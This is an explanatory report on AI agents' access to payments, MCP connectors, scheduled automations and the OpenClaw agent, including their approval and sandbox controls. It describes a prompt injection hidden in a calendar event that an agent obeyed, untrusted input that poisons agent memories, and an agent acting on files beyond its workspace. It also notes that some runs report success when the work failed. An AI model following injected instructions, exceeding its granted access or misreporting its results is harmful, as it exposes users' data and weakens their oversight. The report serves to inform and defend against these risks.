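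Many companies block AI agents. Constantin reports that two days before the Wallet's launch, United Airlines announced a ban on agents booking tickets. Constantin also reports restrictions on agents at Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan, and Engadget reports them at Delta. Fraud systems may also reject legitimate purchases that look automated.

| Scheme | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Cut back in March 2026 after opening in the US |
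| ChatGPT Wallet | Live for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible US cards |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | In use by partners; wider testing with more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Enabled for all US card issuers since November 2025; Shopify's Shop Pay uses it |
| AP2 | A published specification; Google Cloud and the payment company Nexi are developing a European service on open standards |
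| Circle Agent Stack | Launched in May 2026 |

The Visa figures come from Visa (2026) and describe a programme for preparing and testing systems, so they do not show that customers of all 175 issuers can already use an agent to make purchases.

### What the UK study found about payment tools

Stein counted the public MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) that could execute payments. The number rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public agent tools of every kind grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as agent tools overall. Payment tools came from about 8% of the servers in the final dataset.

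A language model classified each server from its documentation on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Score | Payment ability |
|---:|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Reads payment information, such as invoices |
| 2 | Creates a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pays through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pays directly, for example on a blockchain |

The scale records how a payment happens, not whether a person approves it, so an agent that scores 3 could ask for approval every time or never ask. Six human reviewers agreed with the model's labels 83% of the time. The count of 1,578 servers may include some that only display invoices, because the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", while Stein's text describes servers that can execute payments.

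The count also misses some agents that can pay. Desktop Commander, which can run any command on a computer, scored 0 because it is not designed for payments. An agent that pays with a saved card in a browser would be left out for the same reason.

The study was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and Stein describes the monitoring as a trial with the UK's financial authorities. It was meant to give early warning of payments that might be harder to oversee or reverse, especially in cryptocurrency. A Coinbase wallet tool appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before Coinbase announced an agent wallet. Tool counts don't measure financial risk, but Stein suggests using such signs to decide which companies to interview or ask for usage data.

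Downloads of payment tools also grew, but they don't measure how much money moved. A download records an installation, which a developer might never fund, or might use for one test or for thousands of payments. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the whole study, and they exclude servers that run remotely.

### How much agents have paid

Card companies have disclosed very little about the volume of agent payments. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions in controlled pilots with real purchases, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant overall. The Paypers' *Mastercard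 and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard saw volumes rising every week, but gives no total.

Nobody outside the companies has audited their statements. Miebach's statement is fairly credible because Mastercard sells agent payments and has little reason to understate them.

The forecasts are much larger. Visa predicted that "millions" of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. That season had only just begun at the end of November, so the prediction could still come true, but on 18 November Visa was still recruiting shops and payment companies to test whether their systems could handle such purchases. According to Cointelegraph, the market research company Juniper Research forecast in April that agent purchases would total $8 billion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2030. The 2026 figure doesn't necessarily contradict Mastercard,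 whose network handles trillions of dollars a year, but neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public figures confirm it.

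## Connectors through the Model Context Protocol

The payment tools that Stein counted all reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that also connects agents to thousands of tools for mail, calendars, databases and code. Someone writes one program for a service, called an MCP server, and any agent that supports MCP can use it. Vendors usually call the result a connector. Without a shared standard, a developer would have to write a separate link for every pairing of an agent and a service.

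### One calendar request, step by step

The agent's program, such as Claude or Codex, is the host. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host creates a component called a client for each server the user connects, and each client communicates only with its own server. The server can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine, and it need not come from the company whose data it reaches. For example, the server documented in *Google Calendar MCP server* comes from Workato, which sells automation software.

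Suppose a user has connected that server and asks the agent to find a free hour on Thursday and book a call with a colleague. Under the protocol, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs.
2. The host gives the list to the model together with the user's request. The model picks `get_availability` and fills in the date.
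3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those inputs. The server checks the calendar and returns the free times.
4. The model chooses three o'clock and picks `create_default_event`. The host may stop here and ask the user for approval.
5. Once the event exists, the model picks `add_attendees_to_event` and supplies the colleague's email address.

The task needs three tools, but the connector also gives the agent `delete_event`. It also includes `create_focus_time_event`, which sounds harmless but automatically declines meetings, so a model that used it to keep Thursday afternoon free would also turn down colleagues' invitations. The model's only source for this is the tool's description, which the server's developer writes.

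### Where authorisation happens

The Model Context Protocol's draft authorisation specification uses OAuth for remote servers. When a client first contacts a protected server, the server refuses the request and can name the scopes it needs. The client then sends the user to an authorisation server, usually a login page, where the user agrees to those scopes. The authorisation server issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request.

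That token is valid for only one MCP server, which must not pass it on to another service. A third party such as Workato therefore also needs authorisation from Google, and this authorisation limits what the connector can do in the calendar.

Google also has its own calendar server. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists three read-only scopes for it, covering the user's list of calendars, the events in them, and free or busy times. An agent whose token covers only these scopes could find a free hour but could not book a call.

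A client can request more access later. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope, and the client requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. This keeps the first grant small, but the process adds scopes without removing any. If a user approves one extra scope in March and another in June, the client still has both in July, even if the tasks that required them will never come up again.

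Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from the environment instead, so those credentials have the same weakness as other keys that an agent inherits from its user.

Several parties therefore share control over the tools. The server's author decides which tools exist. The user or an administrator decides which servers to connect and which scopes to grant, and the server may shorten its tool list to match. The model chooses which tool to call, and the host decides which calls need approval. The Model Context Protocol draft specification on tools recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but doesn't require any particular form of approval.

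### Adoption and governance

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| January 2025 | About 4,900 public tools and 80,000 server downloads a month |
| End of 2025 | 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index support MCP |
| February 2026 | 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers, and about 14 million server downloads a month |
| July 2026 | More than 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors, and more than 400 million downloads a month of the kits for building servers and clients |

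According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP began as a way for a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, to communicate with a server on the same computer. Independent developers then built connectors faster than the AI companies did. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, ten days after the protocol's release. By Stein's account, Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025 and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

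The July 2026 figures come from two announcements on the same day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of the development kits had passed 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, and that millions of people use the connectors in Claude's directory every day. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) puts monthly downloads at "close to half-a-billion". Neither download figure measures how many people or agents use MCP. Automated systems often download the same package again each time they build or test a program, so one company can account for many downloads.

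The list of companies that helped prepare the July version is better evidence of broad support. Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cloudflare announced support for it, and so did smaller companies such as the design service Figma and the database provider Supabase. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, gave one of the few figures on actual use, reporting that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

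Anthropic no longer runs the protocol alone. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), the July version was the first since the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anyone can file a formal proposal to change the specification, and a feature that the maintainers retire must keep working for at least twelve months.

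The AI companies still have a good deal of influence. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as lead maintainers. Delimarsky works at Anthropic, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer. Employees of these companies therefore help write the rules on approval and labelling that their own companies' products have to follow.

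### How Stein studied 177,436 tools

Researchers can study what agents' tools can do across many products because developers publish their servers' tool lists. For the study, published in March 2026, Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added entries from Smithery, a public registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each was a real server and extracted its tools from the written description. After these checks, 19,388 servers remained, with about nine tools each.

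The same model then sorted every tool into Stein's three classes: perception (such as `read_file`), reasoning (such as a calculator) and action (such as `edit_file`, or a tool that clicks in a browser).

The model also labelled each server as general-purpose or narrow. A general-purpose server gives access to an unrestricted environment, such as the web or a whole computer, while a narrow one connects to a single service, such as a calendar.

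To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning. They labelled samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. On the three classes, they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was a fairly good 0.7. For the distinction between general-purpose and narrow, agreement was 72% and kappa only 0.3, so findings that depend on it are less reliable.

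To measure usage, Stein collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the two main libraries from which programmers install packages. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. Both changes came largely from tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved action tools. Among servers from registered companies, action tools rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%.

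Software work accounts for 67% of the published tools in the dataset and 90% of server downloads. About half the downloads with a known location came from the United States, but these data cover only 528 servers on PyPI, and perhaps few developers in China use PyPI. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as systems administration, with finance the main exception. Stein also found signs that AI coding agents had helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

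### Why published tools and downloads give different shares

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Narrow | 85.7% | 54.6% |

The first column counts each tool once, and the second weights each tool by its server's downloads. Suppose nine servers only read data and have 100 downloads each, while a tenth controls a browser and has 2,000. If every server has ten tools, action tools make up 10% of the published tools but 69% of the downloads (20,000 of 29,000, since each download counts once for every tool on the server).

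Stein's dataset has the same pattern on a large scale. Developers have written thousands of narrow servers that read from one database or website, and most of them have few installs. A few browser and computer-use servers account for a large share of the downloads. Servers from registered companies provide under 5% of the tools but receive 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

Part of the gap may arise because the two columns cover different sets of tools. The first covers all 177,436 tools, while the second covers only the 42,498 on servers with download data. If action tools are more common on those servers than on the rest, the shares would differ even if every server were equally popular.

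The published share is the better measure of what agents could be connected to. The download share is closer to what developers actually connect, although it has its own problems.

### Testing the usage measure

A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent called its tools. Download counts leave out copies that a company stores internally, and they count a new installation each time a developer sets up a new virtual machine. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect developers' experiments rather than agents' routine work.

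The method also counts each server download as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a browser server only to read news sites, all its clicking and typing tools add to the action share. Clicking a link to open an article changes nothing outside the browser but still counts as an action. For these reasons, 65% is probably a poor estimate of how often agents change things, and could be much too high.

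The 3,854 servers with download data are about 20% of the total. The rest include hosted connectors, which a user turns on in Claude or ChatGPT without installing anything. Most of these connect to a single service, so including them would probably lower the general-purpose share. Their effect on the action share is harder to guess, because a mail connector, for example, may be able to send as well as read.

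Stein compared the downloads with use counts from Smithery, which include some hosted servers. Software tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads, which suggests that the download sample leans somewhat towards developers. But the data omit the file and shell tools built into products like Claude Code and Codex, since these don't come from MCP servers, so the study misses much of what coding agents change.

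The big increase in the action share must have come early, when total downloads were small and one popular server could shift the percentage a good deal. The share averaged 64.8% over the whole period, almost the same as its final value of 65%. The later months dominate that average because they had far more downloads, so the share was probably near 65% throughout the months when most installations happened. Stein's fitted curve levels off in the same way.

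Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or, for newer servers, in February 2026. A server from December 2024 that began with only reading tools and added writing tools later would count as having both from the start. That would make the early action share too high and the measured increase too small.

Errors in the model's labels are less likely to explain the trend, because they would need to have changed over time in the same direction. But a mistake on one very popular server could matter, and a random sample of 100 tools would probably miss it.

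The direction of the result is credible because it also appears among the company-run servers and the spread of browser tools is an obvious cause. The safest reading is that developers who install MCP servers now mostly install ones that can change things, and already did well before February 2026.

### Labels, approval prompts and read-only modes

Since March 2025, MCP has had labels, called tool annotations, for distinguishing tools that delete data from tools that search it. A host can use them to ask for approval before a deletion but not before a search.

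| Label | What it records | What MCP assumes without it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | The tool may change things |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, not just add to it | Changes may be destructive |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it is not safe |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content, such as the web | It does |

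The server's author supplies these labels, and nobody has to verify them. An author could label a file-deleting tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, and a host that relied on the label would skip the approval prompt. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the labels while the maintainers were reviewing them. He thought they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with them otherwise. The maintainers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

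In practice, that decision tends to happen when the user installs a server. A March 2026 post on annotations by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that most clients treat installation as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. At that time, no client displayed the labels in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. Many servers had no labels, and clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious assumptions in the table.

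Codex uses tool labels to decide when a connector call needs approval. According to OpenAI, a call that advertises side effects can trigger an approval prompt, and one labelled destructive always requires approval, even if the tool's author has also labelled it read-only. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels. The guarantee covers tools that advertise the destructive label, but OpenAI's page does not specify whether Codex follows the protocol in assuming that an unlabelled tool is destructive.

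If the user has turned on Auto-review, the second agent can decide on these connector calls instead of a person. A user can also set Codex to reject all MCP prompts automatically while still showing other kinds of prompts.

An organisation can require approval for chosen connectors in Claude Code, even in bypass mode. This requirement doesn't depend on labels, so a careless or dishonest server author cannot undo it.

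A read-only scope is a stronger safeguard still. With Google's three calendar scopes, the service that holds the data refuses any attempt to change an event, so protection doesn't depend on the tool's label or the user's attention. GitHub's MCP server has a similar read-only mode. The Model Context Protocol project likewise distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from guarantees, which should come from authorisation, network controls or a sandbox.

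The July 2026 version of MCP also makes it easier for the server to ask for confirmation. The server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Supabase wants to use this before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. The server has more information than the host about what a particular query will do, so its question can be more specific. The server still relies on the host to show the question to a person rather than let the model answer it.

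### How much access users and organisations grant

The Model Context Protocol project's March post gives the most direct figure on breadth of access: about 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode. The rest left the writing tools available, within the limits of their GitHub tokens. Some of them needed to write, and others may have used a narrow token instead, so the figure doesn't show how many granted more access than they needed. It does suggest that only a minority of users turn on an optional restriction, even when it is built into the product.

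Most public figures count the connectors on offer, not those in use. Anthropic's directory of more than 950 servers and its millions of daily users are consistent with most people enabling either one connector or a dozen. The number of tools is easier to estimate. Servers in Stein's dataset have about nine tools each, so a user with five average connectors would have around 45 tools available.

In companies, the person who grants access may not be the person who uses it. Anthropic lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation. Employees then receive access based on their groups in the company's login system, and the connector is ready the first time they log in. This prevents employees from granting permissions haphazardly and lets the company use its existing groups to keep, for example, the payroll connector away from the sales team. However, an employee's agent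 can also have access that the employee never agreed to and may not know about. Anthropic is also testing a way to connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without opening them to the public internet.

Connectors can also be riskier together than any of them is alone. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that can read private data, is exposed to text written by strangers and can send information out. With all three, a prompt injection can make the agent leak the data. Researchers demonstrated the risk of combining connectors by hiding instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. An agent that had both a calendar server and a tool for running code on the computer followed them. Someone approving each connector separately could miss this risk, because a calendar and a coding tool each look ordinary.

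Each of MCP's four labels describes a single tool, so a host can't tell from them that a session has acquired all three abilities. By March 2026 developers had filed five proposals for additional labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. The project's post on the July release mentions none of these proposals.

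## Agents that run on a schedule or when an event occurs

A person who has connected an agent to their mail and code can watch what it does with them, but they may not be watching when a timer or an incoming message starts it. An approval prompt that appears at two in the morning will probably go unanswered.

### When nobody can answer a prompt

An action that would normally need approval then has four possible outcomes:

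- It goes ahead, because someone allowed it beforehand or turned approval off.
- The product refuses it, and the agent carries on without it.
- A second model decides.
- The run stops and waits for a person.

Permission given in advance can cover cases that the person who gave it didn't foresee. A refusal may leave part of the job undone, and waiting can delay everything that follows.

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to companies, makes local automations in its CoCo Desktop agent wait when they need approval to use a tool. It advises users to watch the first run of each new automation and approve the tools it asks for, so that later runs don't stall. A bypass mode removes the prompts. The supervised run is a sensible way to find out what a job needs, but it shows only the tools used in that run.

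### Long sessions, schedules, events and continuous processes

A person starts a long single session and may then walk away. In Claude Code, the `/goal` command keeps Claude working turn after turn to meet a condition. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt in an open session, as often as once a minute. These repeating tasks expire after seven days.

A scheduled run starts at a set time from a saved prompt, usually in a new session. Codex also has "thread automations", which resume an existing conversation every few minutes, daily or weekly, with its earlier contents still available.

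An event-triggered agent starts when something happens outside it, such as a new email, a pull request or a burst of errors on a website. The owner writes the instructions, but someone else often triggers the run and supplies some of the text the agent reads.

A continuous process stays on and wakes itself repeatedly. OpenClaw can run this way, and its *Codex approval and sandbox modes* says that OpenClaw turns off Codex's approvals and sandbox by default so that unattended wake-ups don't stall.

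### Limits in four products

ChatGPT had scheduled tasks first. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Enhances ChatGPT with Proactive Task Management Features* dates the beta to 14 January 2025, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* puts the limit at ten active tasks. Coding products followed in 2026. The Codex app launched in February, according to *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (2026), and Cursor released Automations on 5 March, according to AI Directory (2026). Anthropic opened a research preview of "routines" on 14 April, as *Claude Code Routines* records, and has since renamed them scheduled tasks.

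The table is based on each company's documentation: OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (October 2026) and *Automations* (May), Anthropic's page (November) and Cursor's *Automations* (November).

| | ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Codex automations | Claude Code cloud scheduled tasks | Cursor Automations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the agent runs** | Mostly in ChatGPT's online service | The user's computer | Anthropic's cloud, or the organisation's own servers | Cursor's cloud, or the team's own machines |
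| **Shortest interval** | One hour, or one day on the Free plan | Minutes, for thread automations | One hour | None stated |
| **Events that can start it** | Gmail, Slack and GitHub activity | None listed | GitHub activity and API calls | Code hosts, Slack, Linear, Sentry, PagerDuty and webhooks |
| **If an action needs approval** | The task pauses | The action fails | A classifier decides, but some actions wait | The page describes no approval prompt |
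| **How to stop it** | Pause or delete the task | Use the automations pane; project automations need the app running | Switch it off or delete it; an organisation's owner can stop everyone's | Turn it off or delete it; team admins can also disable it |

Codex automations still needed the computer on and the app running in August, according to *Codex Automations for Long-Running Tasks* (2026). Claude Code's local automations have the same restriction. They can run every minute and use local files, while its cloud automations run at most once an hour but work with the laptop closed.

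ChatGPT's limits still allow a good deal of unattended work. A Plus subscriber can have five active tasks, so five hourly ones would run 120 times a day. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total, so they could run at the hourly limit all day. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a weekly update task that the user didn't set up.

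In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed permission prompts for its cloud tasks as "No (runs autonomously)". By November, new runs started in auto mode where it was available, in which a classifier reviewed actions that would otherwise need approval. If an action matches an ask rule or the classifier has blocked too many attempts, the run stops and waits, whereas a scripted run would skip the action and continue.

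### Credentials that last between runs

A scheduled agent needs access that works when its user is away. ChatGPT's tasks use the apps the user has connected, such as Gmail. If the user shares a task, the recipient gets its instructions but has to use their own connections. Codex works on the user's computer, within the sandbox the user has chosen.

Claude Code's cloud tasks use the owner's GitHub access and connectors, so a message the agent posts in Slack appears under the owner's name. Every connector on the account is included by default, including its write tools. A task created to check documentation could therefore also have access to the user's mail, unless the user removes that connector. In its November page, Anthropic recommends storing keys for other services as "network secrets". The web product previously had no secrets store, and this appears to fill that gap.

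If the GitHub connection expires, the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects. After 72 hours without a connection, the task turns off, and the owner has to turn it back on.

Cursor lets a team run an automation as the person who created it or as a service account, a separate account that belongs to the automation. A service account lets the team keep the automation running after its creator leaves. Archiving or deleting that account stops the automation. Deleting the automation also revokes its keys.

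### Text from people who don't own the agent

Event triggers make prompt injection harder to notice because an attacker may be able to start the run as well as supply the text the agent reads. If a ChatGPT task responds to every new email, anyone who knows the address can start it. A filter on the sender or subject limits which emails can start it.

When an outside program starts a Claude Code task through its API, Anthropic labels any text sent with the request as untrusted. Claude should treat that text as background unless the saved prompt includes a specific instruction to act on it. According to Anthropic, the saved prompt itself counts as an assignment but "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. An owner who wants to permit a risky action in advance therefore has to change the settings rather than write the permission into the prompt.

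Cursor blocks most runs on pull requests from forks (copies of a repository that outsiders may control), because running a fork's code with the original repository's permissions isn't safe. GitHub offers Copilot automations only in private and internal repositories, which excludes public projects where anyone can file an issue.

By default, Cursor's automations also keep notes, called memories, from one run to the next. Cursor warns that untrusted input could create malicious memories that affect later runs. Users can view, edit and delete memories or turn the feature off.

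### A nightly triage of bug reports

Suppose a team keeps its bug reports as GitHub issues in a private repository. The team wants an agent to start at 2 a.m., read the new reports, label them, assign each to a developer, run tests to reproduce the most serious bug and post a summary in Slack. Anthropic suggests a similar weeknight job. The table lists the permissions needed and how each product could grant them.

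| Permission | Claude Code cloud task | Codex automation |
|---|---|---|
| Read new reports | The owner's GitHub access | The GitHub plugin |
| Change labels and assign developers | The same access | The same plugin, if the call needs no approval |
| Read the code | A repository the owner selects, copied afresh for each run | The project folder on the owner's computer |
| Run the tests | Shell commands, subject to the classifier | Allowed in `workspace-write` mode |
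| Post the summary in one Slack channel | A Slack connector, acting as the owner | A Slack plugin |
| Start at 2 a.m. | A schedule | A schedule, with the computer on and the app running |

The list leaves out installing software, closing reports, merging code and writing to customers. But it is only the owner's plan, and a product enforces only the parts that match its settings.

One night, the agent can't reproduce a bug without a library the project doesn't have. The two products would handle the installation differently under their documented rules.

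In Claude Code, the classifier reviews the command. If it approves, the installation goes ahead even though it wasn't on the list, because the default cloud environment can reach the sites that distribute software packages. The installation affects a temporary copy of the project, not the owner's laptop. If the owner had added an ask rule for installations, the run would stop and wait, and an owner who opened it at nine would find the prompt instead of a summary.

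**In Codex**, the automation uses the approval policy `never` if the organisation allows it. In `workspace-write` mode, the installation then fails without a prompt, as in the earlier example of the date bug. Codex can still label the other reports and note that it couldn't reproduce this bug. The owner could add a rule allowing the installation command on later nights, but unless the rule also named the library, it would allow every other package too.

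Failed runs can be easy to miss. Claude Code marks a run "Succeeded" if the session ended normally, even if the network blocked a request or Claude couldn't finish the work, so the owner has to read the transcript to find out whether the task was done. OpenAI recommends testing a prompt in an ordinary Codex conversation before scheduling it, then reviewing the first few scheduled results.

### How long agents work before a person steps in

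Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined.

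These figures cover only interactive sessions and predate Anthropic's routines. They measure how long Claude worked between contributions from the user, who may have been watching throughout, so they can't show how long scheduled runs last.

The study's data from Anthropic's API cover work that is closer to unattended. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's checks found that the model classifying the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so probably at least about a quarter had nobody involved. The same model scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and monitoring email for urgent messages averaged 7.5 and 1.7. Jobs like these suit a schedule or an event trigger, and a mistake in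 one usually matters less than a mistaken payment or deletion.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much tighter limits. The researchers surveyed people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems with an answer about how many steps they took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew partly on the researchers' professional networks. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

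The survey describes the usual limit across many systems, whereas Anthropic's 45 minutes is the length of a very rare turn in one product. Claude Code's median turn is also short, at 45 seconds, which may leave time for only a few steps. The survey counts each system once, however much it is used, while Anthropic counts every turn, so heavy users contribute more. Steps also don't convert neatly into minutes, because one step could start a test that takes half an hour.

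Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had built agents that followed a preset sequence of tasks. Claude Code, by contrast, usually works out its own steps. Several of the teams kept their agents reliable by restricting what the agents could do, for example by letting an agent diagnose a fault but leaving the repair to an engineer.

An agent limited to ten steps can still run unattended. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that takes eight steps at 2 a.m. and leaves a draft for someone to check at 9 a.m. would count towards the 68%.

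## OpenClaw: a self-hosted agent with full access to the computer

OpenClaw is a program that people install on their own computer, and it combines most of the kinds of access covered so far. It has a shell, the user's chat accounts, a store of credentials and a timer that starts it even when nobody has sent it a message. By default, it can do almost anything the user's account on the computer can do, and it runs commands without asking first.

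### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, launched OpenClaw in 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, the project became Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a name change, then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. According to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, it started as a way to reach a coding agent through WhatsApp and gained plugins for email, calendars and web browsing. This let people who had never opened a coding tool use one from their phone.

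OpenClaw spread very quickly in early 2026. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it had 346,000 stars on GitHub, though stars show interest rather than use. It is still open source, and outside programmers contribute changes. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly advises the maintainers, who by September 2026 were keeping a long-term-support version alongside their frequent releases.

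### How the parts work together

The main part is the gateway, a program that stays on and connects the chat apps, the language model and the tools. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes the design as it stood in February 2026. If the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking for the total of last month's invoices, the request goes roughly like this:

1. The gateway receives the message and checks who sent it.
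2. It gathers the chat history, the installed skills and the list of permitted tools, and passes them to the model. The owner chooses the model, which can run in the cloud or on the same computer.
3. The model picks a tool, such as a shell command that searches the documents folder.
4. The command runs with the rights of the account that runs the gateway.
5. The gateway sends the answer back through WhatsApp and saves a transcript.

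The agent's memory includes those saved transcripts and an index for searching them. In January 2026, all direct messages went into one main session by default, so the agent could continue on Telegram what the owner had started on WhatsApp.

Like other agents, OpenClaw can gain abilities through skills, and it has its own marketplace for them, ClawHub. The owner can also pair other devices, called nodes. Once a Mac is paired, the gateway can run commands on it as well as on its own computer.

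OpenClaw can act without a new message in two ways. The gateway periodically starts the agent, in what is called a heartbeat, and gives it a file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, where the owner can leave standing instructions. The owner can also schedule separate jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), version 2026.2.6 changed the default for new jobs from waiting for the next heartbeat to waking the agent at once.

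### The default profile

By default, OpenClaw sets fairly strict limits on who can give the agent instructions but very loose limits on what it can then do. The table combines the project's latest documentation, including *Security* and *Security trust model*.

| | Default |
|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same computer, except in containers |
| Direct messages from strangers | On most chat apps, the sender gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves |
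| Group chats | Only approved groups, and usually only when someone mentions the agent |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Shell commands | Run on the host computer without approval prompts |
| Sending messages | Allowed across conversations and chat apps, if the agent has the message tool |
| Several agents on one gateway | Unsandboxed agents can read each other's sessions and send each other messages |

The project calls these "conservative defaults". The description is reasonable for the first three rows but not for the sandbox and shell, where Codex and even Claude Code's auto mode start with more restrictions.

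ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October 2026 test by Parvez Mohammed, who ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. The sandbox was off, which OpenClaw's own audit had flagged, and without a sandbox the workspace folder does not confine the agent. ClawBeat nevertheless treats the result as an agent getting beyond its intended sandbox.

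OpenClaw may have started running commands without prompts by default during 2026. On 20 January, its *Exec approvals* (2026) compared approvals to a safety interlock and said that commands were refused by default when a prompt was needed but nobody could see it. A later copy of the page describes running without prompts as "now the default", and the May documentation for version 2026.5.7 gives the same default. The word "now" suggests that the default had become more permissive, but these pages don't establish which version changed it, or whether a fresh installation in January prompted for every command.

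### Settings that narrow it

An owner can change both the approval rule and the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in its latest version, lists five modes for shell commands on the host:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it |
| `allowlist` | It runs if it is on the owner's list; otherwise OpenClaw refuses it without asking |
| `ask` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise the owner gets a prompt |
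| `auto` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise an automatic reviewer allows it once, denies it or asks the owner |
| `full` (the default) | It runs |

OpenClaw also has presets for host commands. `cautious` runs listed commands, asks for approval to run any others, and refuses them if nobody can answer. With that preset, a heartbeat in the middle of the night could run only the commands the owner had already listed. `deny-all` blocks every host command, and `yolo` restores the open setting.

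An entry for `python3` alone is as broad as the same rule in Codex, but the owner can limit it to one file by adding a pattern for the arguments. A stricter setting, off by default, catches code typed directly into a command, as in `python -c`.

The sandbox is a firmer limit. OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in a Docker or Podman container, on another machine or in OpenShell, a separate sandbox system. According to OpenClaw, the standard container has no network access, has a read-only system and runs as an ordinary user rather than an administrator. While a sandbox is active, OpenClaw rejects requests to run individual commands on the host. Owners can configure sandboxing separately for each agent, for example leaving a personal agent unsandboxed while giving a family agent read-only tools.

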